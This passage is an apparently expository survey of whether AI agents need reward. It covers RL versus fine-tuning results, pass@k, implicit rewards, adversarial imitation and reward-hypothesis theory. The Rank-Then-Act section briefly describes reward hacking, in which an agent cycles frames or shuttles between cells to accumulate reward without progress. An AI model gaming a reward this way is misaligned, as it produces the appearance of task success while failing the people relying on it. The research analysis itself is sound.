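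The frozen model could already plug in an Ethernet cable reliably, but slowly. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives the median time for this task in control steps, and the robot takes 50 steps per second.

| Who plugs in the cable | Median steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 228 | 4.6 |
| Person operating the robot | 146 | 2.9 |
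| Model after reinforcement learning | 66 | 1.3 |

Half of the final model's attempts were faster than any demonstration in its data. Fine-tuning the model with DAgger, which used the human corrections but not the reward, led to a similar success rate but improved speed much less, because a model that imitates people tends to work at their pace.

Two other groups report large gains. For *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026), average success on four real-robot tasks rose from 30% after supervised fine-tuning to 57.5% after reinforcement learning on recorded attempts. It reached 100% after further practice in which people corrected the robot, so the whole gain can't be attributed to reward alone. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), feedback from a world model raised average success on four tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%.

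### Language models under changed rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared the two kinds of training on two tasks. One was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to follow directions through city streets. Training used compass directions such as "north", and the test used relative ones such as "left".

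Every model began with some supervised fine-tuning, because otherwise it didn't follow the answer format well enough for reinforcement learning to work. One copy of each model then continued with supervised fine-tuning and another with reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy under the changed rules. For navigation, accuracy is the share of correct steps.

| Task | Starting point | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
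|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The researchers compared the methods by computation, which removes one common confound. But the model trained with reinforcement learning could also revise its answer after a program checked it. With only one check per problem, the improvement under the changed rules nearly disappeared, so the reward may have helped mainly in combination with this feedback.

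*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) repeated the card-game experiment and tracked the models throughout training. Accuracy under the changed rules peaked early in supervised fine-tuning and then fell, while accuracy under the original rules kept rising.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning, at its peak | Supervised fine-tuning, at the end | After reinforcement learning |
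|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% |

Neither model ended above its earlier peak. Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly restored what too much supervised fine-tuning had damaged. On this evidence, a developer could have got much of the benefit by stopping the supervised stage sooner. But the developer would have to know when to stop, and the researchers found the peak by testing on the changed rules. They also report that reinforcement learning can't fully repair a model after a very long supervised stage.

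The figures for Qwen deserve little weight. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 234 problems. If that was its size, Qwen's score fell by only six problems and then rose by six. Llama's fell by 20, a drop not easily explained by chance.

### New ability or greater reliability

Reinforcement learning can produce large gains in mathematics. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its model R1 describes R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning after next-token prediction, without supervised fine-tuning in between. It was rewarded only for the correctness of its final answer and for following the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Researchers disagree about whether such training teaches a model new ways to solve problems or only makes it more reliable at using methods it already had.

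The disagreement centres on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has one easy and one hard problem. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the easy one in 30% of attempts and the hard one in 2%. Afterwards, it solves the easy one in 95% of attempts and never solves the hard one. The average over the two problems is then:

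| Attempts per problem | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The model trained with reward looks three times as good as the original when each gets one attempt, but the original does much better when each gets 100, because it still occasionally solves the hard problem.

Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*). The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the original models overtook them when allowed many. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts per problem. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning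 made existing solutions more likely and narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions widened that range.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked the written reasoning on some of the hardest problems by hand and found valid solutions, so luck doesn't explain every correct answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its answer was right and a second model judged its reasoning correct. They report that, by this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME even at large $k$.

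Reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions the model tries, so we can expect it to depend on the model's existing abilities. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, show that a cloned policy may never take some actions that its demonstrator took. Suppose a demonstrator passes an obstacle on the right one time in ten and otherwise on the left. With ten demonstrations, there is a 35% chance that all of them go left. If they do, the clone never goes right, so it can't learn from practice whether the right-hand route is better.

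Wagenmaker and colleagues' remedy allows for uncertainty about what the demonstrator would do, given so few examples. In this case, one can add an imaginary example of each direction, so the policy goes right one time in twelve. With many demonstrations, the imaginary examples hardly matter, and the policy is almost the same as an ordinary clone. They report that such policies improve considerably more than ordinary clones under reinforcement learning, in simulation and on real robots, and perform no worse before it.

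The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that longer training can extend the range of problems a model solves. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training kept the model close to a reference model, which the researchers periodically reset so that the trained model could move further from its starting point. On some puzzles, the original model failed every attempt, however many the researchers sampled, while the trained model succeeded consistently. The range grew least where the original model was already strong, including in much of mathematics.

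Both results can be right, since they concern different problems and lengths of training. There is also no sharp line between a new ability and a more reliable one. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write a correct solution to any problem that has one. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%. If training raises that rate to 90%, it is technically defensible to say the model already had the ability, but of little practical use.

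Extra attempts also help only if something can pick out the correct one. A program can test 100 versions of a piece of code and discard the failures, but a robot's failed attempts can have physical consequences, such as spilled coffee. The robot that plugged in a cable faster than any of its demonstrations is further evidence against the view that reward only selects among copied behaviours.

Some gains don't require an informative reward. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correct answers. The effect was largely absent in other model families. Qwen's earlier training seems to have produced useful behaviors that almost any further training of this kind brings out, so experiments on Qwen alone are weak evidence about what models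 learn from a reward.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sought similar gains without further training. They raise the probability of each complete answer to a power, such as 4, and sample from the result, which makes already likely answers much more common. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the distribution one token at a time. Suppose a model starts 60% of its answers with "First" and 40% with "Let". The "First" answers are split evenly among six versions, each with a probability of 10%, while the "Let" answers are all identical. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers raises the share starting with "Let" to 73%, whereas squaring only the first word's probabilities raises the share starting with "First" to 69%.

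Calculating this for every possible answer is impossible, so the method repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and accepts or rejects each change according to its probability. The table compares the method with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Both start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | MATH-500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (writing code) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.6% | 32.9% |
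| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Sampling from sharpened answers | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% |

The untouched model thus recovers most of the gain in mathematics and does slightly better on code, which supports the view that this reinforcement learning mainly sharpened existing abilities. However, the method generates about nine times as many tokens for every answer, whereas training is done only once. Like training on a model's own confidence, it can't correct a confident mistake.

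### Whether current agents use reward

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) says the company's reasoning models are trained to reason through reinforcement learning, but doesn't state how much of their ability comes from that stage. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder claims that most of the computation for training language models now goes into reinforcement learning. The essay is a robotics researcher's opinion piece, so it is weaker evidence than a developer's own figures would be. He describes robot learning as still mostly imitation, with human corrections, and expects it to need reinforcement learning to become reliable.

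Physical Intelligence's 2026 documents show why it can be hard to sort agents into those with and without reward. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model for many tasks that learns to predict actions by supervised learning. Its training data are labelled for speed, quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and mistakes. In use, the model receives a request for top quality, no mistakes and a fast pace. Without further training for each task, it matched the specialised versions of $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ on espresso, laundry and boxes, and completed more laundry and boxes per hour than they did.

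The new model's training data include attempts that $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ made during its reinforcement learning, so the result isn't clearly a victory for supervised learning alone. When Ai and colleagues left out all the attempts that robots had made on their own during evaluations, the new model did worse on every task in the comparison. It also did worse when they kept those attempts but removed the labels for speed, quality and mistakes.

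## Rewards hidden inside reward-free methods

π0.7 depends on reward through its training data. In other methods, the link to reward is mathematical. One can rewrite copying, goal-reaching and the avoidance of surprise as reinforcement learning with an implicit reward, a reward function that one can calculate from a method or a policy although nobody supplied it in training. This invites the claim that learning without a reward is just learning with a reward under another name.

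### Fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement learning methods use the policy gradient. The agent produces an answer $y$ to an input $x$, receives a reward, and changes its parameters to make that answer more likely, in proportion to the reward:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises a quantity fastest. Supervised fine-tuning follows the direction $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^{*} \mid x)$, where $y^{*}$ is the demonstrated answer. The model doesn't have to produce any answer itself. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite this direction as an average over the model's own answers:

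$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^{*} \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^{*}]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[y = y^{*}]$ is 1 when the model's answer matches the demonstration and 0 otherwise, so it takes the place of the reward. Dividing by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ gives more weight to answers the model rarely produces.

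Suppose the corridor robot goes right in cell 3 with probability 0.25, and the demonstrated move is "right". A cloning step of size 1 adds $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ to the cell's adjustable number. If the robot instead chooses its own move, three times in four it goes left and receives a reward of 0, so the number doesn't change. One time in four it goes right and receives a reward of 1. This step is weighted by $1/0.25 = 4$, so it adds $4 \times 0.75 = 3$. The average change over many tries is $3/4 = 0.75$, the same as for cloning.

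Without the weight, the average step would be 0.19. If the robot went right once in a hundred tries, cloning would add 0.99, while an unweighted reward learner would add 0.0099 on average. The weight exactly makes up for how rarely the robot goes right, which is the advantage of a demonstration.

Wu and colleagues say the rewritten formula is only for theoretical analysis, since real fine-tuning computes the left-hand side directly. But the analysis led them to a new training method. They attribute unstable training to the weight, which can be enormous for an unlikely word in a demonstration. Their method cancels the weight by multiplying the loss for each token by the token's current probability. Applied to whole answers, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning on the 0-or-1 reward for a match, with the average calculated exactly instead of estimated by sampling. On five mathematics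 tests, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% with the weight cancelled.

The remedy doesn't work everywhere. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) also tried it on medical questions and added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The table gives average accuracy after training on 10,000 examples, with a different base model for each subject.

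| Training | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 31.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.7% | 33.4% |
| Weight cancelled | 27.8% | 29.2% |
| Weight cancelled, with penalty | 28.8% | 42.0% |

Zhu and colleagues found that cancelling the weight makes training concentrate on answers the model already considers likely, so the model drifts away from where it started. Medical training also has to teach facts the model doesn't know yet, whose words start out unlikely, so the weight can look like a flawed reward and still sometimes be useful. With 100,000 examples, however, cancelling the weight still beat ordinary fine-tuning on medicine, by 38.1% to 35.7%.

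*GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula and then adds a real reward. For each problem, the method collects one expert answer, three answers from a stronger model and four from the model being trained. It scores all eight and encourages those that beat the group's average. On one mathematics test, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 46.5% to 70.5%, compared with 60.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, GFT also discourages some of the model's own answers because of their scores.

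### Reading a reward out of a trained model

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a set of demonstrations. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that fine-tuning a language model is a special case of one such method, inverse Q-learning.

Before a language model gives probabilities, it computes a number for each possible next token. The proof treats these numbers as values $Q(s,a)$, like the entries in the corridor robot's table. From them it defines a value for the whole state, $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, so that $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. The implied reward for an action is $Q(s,a) - V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state. Inverse Q-learning looks for values that make the left-hand side of this equation as large as possible on the demonstrations:

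$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big] - V(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The first step only regroups the terms, given that $V$ is zero at the end. Fine-tuning maximises the right-hand side. The proof requires no discounting, only one possible result for each action, and no extra penalty on the reward from the method. The second condition holds for text, because choosing a token just appends it.

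The last two moves of a demonstration in the corridor show the calculation:

| Cell | $Q$ for right | $Q$ for left | $V$ | $\log \pi$ for right | Implied reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.13 | −0.13 | 2 − 1.31 = 0.69 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.31 | −0.31 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The two rewards add up to 1.69. Subtracting the 2.13 for the starting cell gives −0.44, which is also the sum of the two log-probabilities.

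However, adding 5 to both values in cell 4 leaves the robot's behavior and loss unchanged, because the action probabilities depend only on the difference between the values. $V$ for cell 4 rises to 6.31, so the implied reward for going right from cell 3 becomes −4.31, and the reward for the last move becomes 6. Fine-tuning therefore determines the policy but not how the implied reward is divided among the moves.

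To get a usable reward, Li and colleagues compare the finished model with a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning:

$$\hat{r}(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{final}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s)$$

A token whose probability rose from 10% to 40% in the second half of training gets a reward of 1.39, and one whose probability fell from 40% to 10% gets −1.39. Subtracting the earlier log-probability matters because log-probabilities are never positive, so without the subtraction the shortest answers would tend to get the highest total rewards. In one example problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal pay for five hours of overtime. When Li and colleagues changed the 1.2 in the correct solution to 2.2, the wrong digit received a low reward.

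They then trained each fine-tuned model further by having it write its own answers to the same prompts and giving it this reward for every token. On three tests, with GPT-4o as the judge, the new versions of four models won 55% to 67% of comparisons with the fine-tuned ones. Without the subtraction, they won 40% to 51%. Two other methods that train further using only the demonstrations won 51% to 61%, so the gain doesn't come only from more training.

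The result shows that a fine-tuned model contains information that can serve as a reward, but not that the model was already using it as one. The second stage was ordinary reinforcement learning, which scored the model's own answers for the first time.

### Adversarial imitation

Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, uses a reward openly, although people supply only demonstrations. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes a loop of three steps:

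1. The agent acts, and the program records its moves.
2. A network called the discriminator trains to tell the agent's moves from the expert's.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise a reward computed from the discriminator's output.

If $D(s,a)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a move came from the expert, a common choice of reward is

$$r(s,a) = -\ln\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)$$

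A move that the discriminator rates as 90% likely to be the expert's earns a reward of 2.30, one at 50% earns 0.69, and one at 10% earns 0.11. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the policy's goal as maximising this reward, and so fooling the discriminator. UfO, which learns from recordings without actions, also ends with a stage in which the policy has to fool a discriminator.

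The choice of formula can change what the agent learns from the same demonstrations. The reward above is never negative, so a long run can collect more of it than a short one. Suppose the corridor robot shuttles between cells 3 and 4, and the discriminator rates each move right from cell 3 at 50%. The robot then earns at least 0.69 every two moves for as long as it keeps shuttling, but nothing more once it reaches the charger. If the reward is instead $\ln D(s,a)$, which is never positive, the robot has an incentive to end the run quickly.

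A discriminator's reward also doesn't describe a lasting goal. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that it may not correspond to any true reward, even though maximising it makes the agent match how often the expert visits each state and takes each action there. Once the agent copies the expert perfectly, the discriminator can do no better than give every move a 50% chance of being the expert's, so every move earns the same reward, 0.69. A new robot trained on that final reward would have no reason to prefer one move over another.

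### Filtering and goal-reaching

When a developer keeps the successful demonstrations and discards the rest, the filter acts as a reward of 1 or 0. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show how copying the remaining runs relates to maximising that reward. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$ be the probability that whoever supplied the data would produce a run $\tau$, $p_\theta(\tau)$ the probability that the trained policy would, and $R(\tau)$ the filter's decision. Because $x \ge 1 + \ln x$ for every positive number, the policy's success rate satisfies

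$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} R(\tau)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R(\tau) \ln p_\theta(\tau)\big] + \text{constant}$$

Runs with $R = 0$ contribute nothing to the right-hand side, so it reduces to the usual cloning objective on the runs that passed. Fine-tuning on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on the success rate rather than the success rate itself.

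For example, a robot in cell 4 goes left or right with equal probability, and the filter keeps only the moves into the charger. If a new policy goes right with probability $p$, its success rate is $p$ and the bound is $0.5\,(1 + \ln(p/0.5))$.

| Probability of going right | Success rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.85 |

The bound rises with the success rate, so copying helps, but the gap between them grows as the policy moves away from its data. Qin and Springenberg narrow the gap by weighting each run according to how likely the current policy is to produce it. With this change, a language model reached 66.7% on AIME 2024 and outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

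Unfiltered demonstrations are the extreme case. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary fine-tuning as the case in which every reward is +1 and the data don't depend on the model. With these rewards, every policy that stays within the kinds of run in the data has $J = 1$, whether or not it resembles the demonstrator. The pull toward copying comes entirely from the gap between the bound and the reward, which is smallest when the policy matches the data.

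It also matters whose runs are filtered. For Fara-7B, the judges filtered another system's attempts. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes a computer-using agent trained in rounds on runs that passed a check. Each round restarts from the same base model with a larger set of runs. A final stage of reinforcement learning then rewards the agent directly, using programs that check each task. To the extent that the filtered runs are the agent's own, the earlier rounds already reward it crudely.

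Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) can be seen as filtering past runs separately for each goal. For the goal "cell 3", it copies the stretches of past runs that arrived in cell 3. Its implicit reward is 1 for arriving at the goal at the chosen time and 0 otherwise. The bound for filtering also applies to GCSL, with the agent's average behaviour across all its goals as the source of data. Contrastive reinforcement learning corresponds more closely to a reward, since its networks estimate the expected return from a reward for arriving at the goal, up to a constant for each goal.

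### Preferences as log rewards

Active inference chooses between plans partly by the average of $\ln p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is the agent's built-in expectations about its observations. An ordinary planner that received $\ln p(o)$ as its reward for each observation would treat this term the same way. The corridor robot expected to be at the charger with 96% probability and in each other cell with 1%, so its reward is −0.04 at the charger and −4.61 elsewhere. When all plans have the same length, adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change how the plans rank, so these rewards are equivalent to 4.56 at the charger and 0 elsewhere.

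Rewards can also be converted into expectations by setting $p(o)$ in proportion to $e^{r(o)}$. A reward of 1 at the charger and 0 in the other four cells becomes an expectation of 40% for the charger and 15% for each other cell. Raising the charger's reward to 10 raises its expectation to more than 99.9%. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it can change the plan in active inference, because the agent weighs its preferences against gaining information.

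A reward that depends only on observations cannot reproduce that drive. Suppose a sign tells the robot which of two equally likely places holds the charger. The robot gains $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, in information by reading it. Reading it again gains nothing, although the robot sees the same sign. One could still write the gain as a curiosity reward calculated from the robot's beliefs. This would be reinforcement learning over what the robot knows as well as where it is, with an extra reward that is different from the designer's preferences.

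### Rank-Then-Act

*Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) calls its method reward-free, meaning that the environment supplies no reward, but both stages of the method use reinforcement learning.

In the first stage, a model that processes images and text sees frames from an expert's video. The first frame stays in place, and the rest are shuffled. The model has to rank the shuffled frames by how far the task has progressed. Its reward is the Spearman correlation between its ranking and the true order. For $n$ frames without ties, this is

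$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of frame $i$. With four frames, a perfect ranking scores 1, one that swaps the middle two scores 0.8, and a reversed one scores −1.

In the second stage, the ranking model stays fixed while an agent plays. Every 15 steps, the model ranks shuffled frames from the agent's recent play, and the agent's reward is the correlation between this ranking and the order in which the frames occurred. If the agent is making progress, later frames should look more advanced, so the correlation is high. Maksyuta and colleagues themselves call this correlation the agent's sole reward.

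They tested the method on three levels of the puzzle game Catrap and the opening of a Kirby game. The table gives success rates, averaged over five training runs.

| Reward for the agent | Catrap 2 | Catrap 4 | Catrap 6 | Kirby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking model without the first stage | 47% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Success at the end of the level | 50% | 7% | 20% | 40% |
| Rank-Then-Act | 100% | 72% | 32% | 7% |

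In Catrap, agents did better when rewarded with the correlation than when rewarded for success, probably because they received the correlation reward every 15 steps and the success reward only at the end. The ranking model also transferred surprisingly well. When it had trained only on videos of simulated robot arms, the agents completed Catrap's levels 4 and 6 in 87% and 53% of attempts, respectively, though these figures come from only three training runs.

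Maksyuta and colleagues suggest that learning from videos may help avoid reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing the task, but their own tests give reason for doubt. They built a recording that cycled forwards and backwards, making no overall progress. With short windows of frames, the reward still kept accumulating. An agent could exploit this much as the corridor robot could earn points by shuttling between two cells. Medium windows suppressed the effect, and very long ones left almost no signal. On some robot tasks, the model also gave high scores to movements that looked plausible but failed.

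### How little a matching reward proves

Adversarial imitation and Rank-Then-Act do use a reward under another name, because the program calculates a number from the agent's behaviour and trains the agent to increase it. For the other methods, the claim that they contain a hidden reward depends on finding a reward that fits the policy, which is easy to do. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Even if that reward is ruled out, a reward of 1 for whatever a policy does and 0 for anything else makes that policy the only optimal one.

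The implicit reward in fine-tuning is of this second kind. It restates the demonstrations without adding any information about their purpose. In the corridor, the reward is 1 for going right because the demonstrator went right, and it would still be higher for going right if someone moved the charger to cell 1.

Rewards that do refer to the task are just as hard to pin down. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions no amount of data can tell apart. One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, a transformation that never changes which policies are best:

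$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ can assign any number to each state, as long as it is 0 where a run ends. Take the corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$ and set $\Phi$ to 1 for cell 4 and 0 elsewhere. Moving from cell 3 to cell 4 now gives a reward of 0.9, moving back gives −1, and entering the charger gives 0. The best policy is still to move right in every cell. Someone who inferred this reward from the robot's behaviour might conclude that its goal was to reach cell 4.

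*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives a numerical example in which a procedure was given full knowledge of an optimal policy and of how the environment responds. The reward it found produced nearly the same policy but clearly differed from the original. Inverse reinforcement learning methods therefore need further assumptions to choose among candidate rewards, and different assumptions can yield different rewards for the same behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists several assumptions, such as preferring a reward whose policy picks each action about as often as the expert does.

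The equivalences led to training methods that beat ordinary fine-tuning on some tasks, and they explain why copying filtered runs improves performance. But they can't establish that a system trained without a reward was responding to one.

### A causal test

A stricter test is to reverse the judgement of something the agent did, while keeping the action and its consequences the same. If training would then produce a different agent, the agent was learning from something that works like a reward.

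Q-learning in the corridor clearly meets this test, because the table stays at zero if the program gives 0 instead of 1 when the robot enters the charger. A robot that copies four recorded moves doesn't meet it, because it never has to move during training, so there are no moves to judge.

A reward, in the sense used here, evaluates something the agent did. The cloning loss doesn't qualify, because it only measures how far the policy's output is from the right answer. If that counted as a reward, so would the error of a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature, and the word would cover all of machine learning.

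The difference between cloning and learning from reward can be small. With the probability of 0.25 from the earlier example, cloning adds 0.75 directly, while a program that lets the robot try moves and gives a weighted reward for "right" adds 0.75 on average. Only the trial-and-error version meets the test. The difference matters when nobody knows the correct move in advance, because cloning needs to be given that move, while trial and error can work with a judge who only recognises success afterwards.

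| Method | What receives a judgement | Does the judgement change the agent in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, including supervised fine-tuning | Nothing the agent did | No |
| Cloning a teacher's filtered runs | The teacher's runs | No |
| DAgger | Nothing; an expert names the right action | No |
| World model with a planner | Imagined plans | No, only its choice of action in use |
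| Active inference with fixed expectations | Imagined plans | No, only its choice of action in use |
| GCSL | Nothing; every run becomes an example | No |
| Contrastive reinforcement learning | Actions the policy proposes | Yes |
| Filtering the agent's own runs | Its runs | Yes |
| Adversarial imitation | Its moves | Yes |
| Curiosity or self-certainty as a reward | Its experience or answers | Yes |
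| Rank-Then-Act | The order of its frames | Yes |
| Tournament rewards, as in ArenaRL | Its attempts, against one another | Yes |
| Direct training on preferences | Pairs of attempts | Yes, if the attempts are its own |

DAgger belongs with cloning because the expert's label for a state doesn't depend on which action the learner took there. The learner's mistakes only determine which states the expert labels. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also classifies training on action labels as supervised learning, even when the policy collected the data.

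GCSL and contrastive reinforcement learning both have an implicit reward for reaching the goal, but they learn differently. In GCSL, whether a robot succeeds makes no difference to what it learns from that run. A robot that aims for the charger and ends up in cell 3 supplies the same examples as one that took the same path while aiming for cell 3. In the contrastive method, the policy learns to favor actions estimated to be more likely to reach the goal, so reversing those estimates would teach it to avoid the goal.

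Evolution without a fitness function is harder to classify. In The Core, a pilot that shoots down another spreads its bits, but the program never scores the victory. Strictly speaking, the method has no hidden reward, because there is no score that could be reversed without changing what happened in the game. But the consequences of the pilots' behaviour still determine which pilots remain, which puts pressure on the population much like a reward for winning would.

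The table covers single training runs and leaves out judgements that people make between them, such as keeping the best of twenty copying robots.

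## Whether everything that pursues goals must maximise a reward

Finding a reward that a given policy maximises is easy and proves little. A stronger claim is that pursuing goals and maximising reward are always the same thing. If so, an agent trained without a reward would either be maximising one anyway or have no goals.

### Two hypotheses about reward

The reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives. If he is right, someone who wants a tidy kitchen can always find a reward for which the best-scoring behaviour is the behaviour they want.

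*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes a separate proposal, that all the abilities associated with intelligence can arise as means to more reward in a complicated world. For example, a squirrel that tries to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the hiding places. Even a reward of 1 for each round pebble collected could lead an agent to study the tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help. The paper also conjectures that powerful agents could learn all this by trial and error.

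Neither claim makes reward necessary in training. The first is about translating goals into rewards, but an agent can also be given a goal directly, for instance as a photograph. Even if reward is enough for intelligence, as the second claim holds, something else may be enough too. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) does suggest in a footnote that a system able to achieve every goal would have to maximise reward "at least implicitly". But a system can maximise a reward implicitly without ever receiving one, as the robot that copied four moves in the corridor does.

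Silver and colleagues come closer to claiming that reward is necessary when they reject the alternatives. They argue that prediction helps an agent understand its experience but gives it no principle for choosing actions. Imitation is limited to what the data already show, and recordings of squirrels collecting nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Avoiding surprise, they argue, can't be directed at a wide range of goals.

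These are fair points about each method on its own, but the robot arm that planned toward a photograph combined prediction with a goal and chose its actions without learning from any reward. The nut harvester is a better argument. The chess models that played better than the people they imitated did so by averaging out those people's mistakes, while AlphaStar needed a reward for winning to play far better than the humans whose games it had copied.

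### When a reward can express a goal

Bowling and colleagues work out which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. When chance plays a part, the preferences are between gambles over histories. They prove that a reward depending only on the agent's latest experience can express these preferences if and only if five conditions hold.

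| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or both are equally good | Be just and be merciful, with no common measure for the two |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Take the prettier of two routes unless it is more than a minute longer |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options doesn't change which is better | Deliver as many parcels as possible with at most a 5% risk of damage |
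| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one | Deliver parcels, but never accept any extra risk of injury to deliver more |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier step can shrink the preference between two futures but can't reverse it | Eat something different at dinner from what you had at lunch |

The rule about routes produces circular preferences. Suppose three routes take 10, 11 and 12 minutes, and each longer route is prettier. The second beats the first and the third beats the second, because each is prettier and only a minute longer, but the first beats the third because it saves two minutes. No set of scores for the routes can reproduce these preferences, just as no ratings for rock, paper and scissors can reproduce which beats which.

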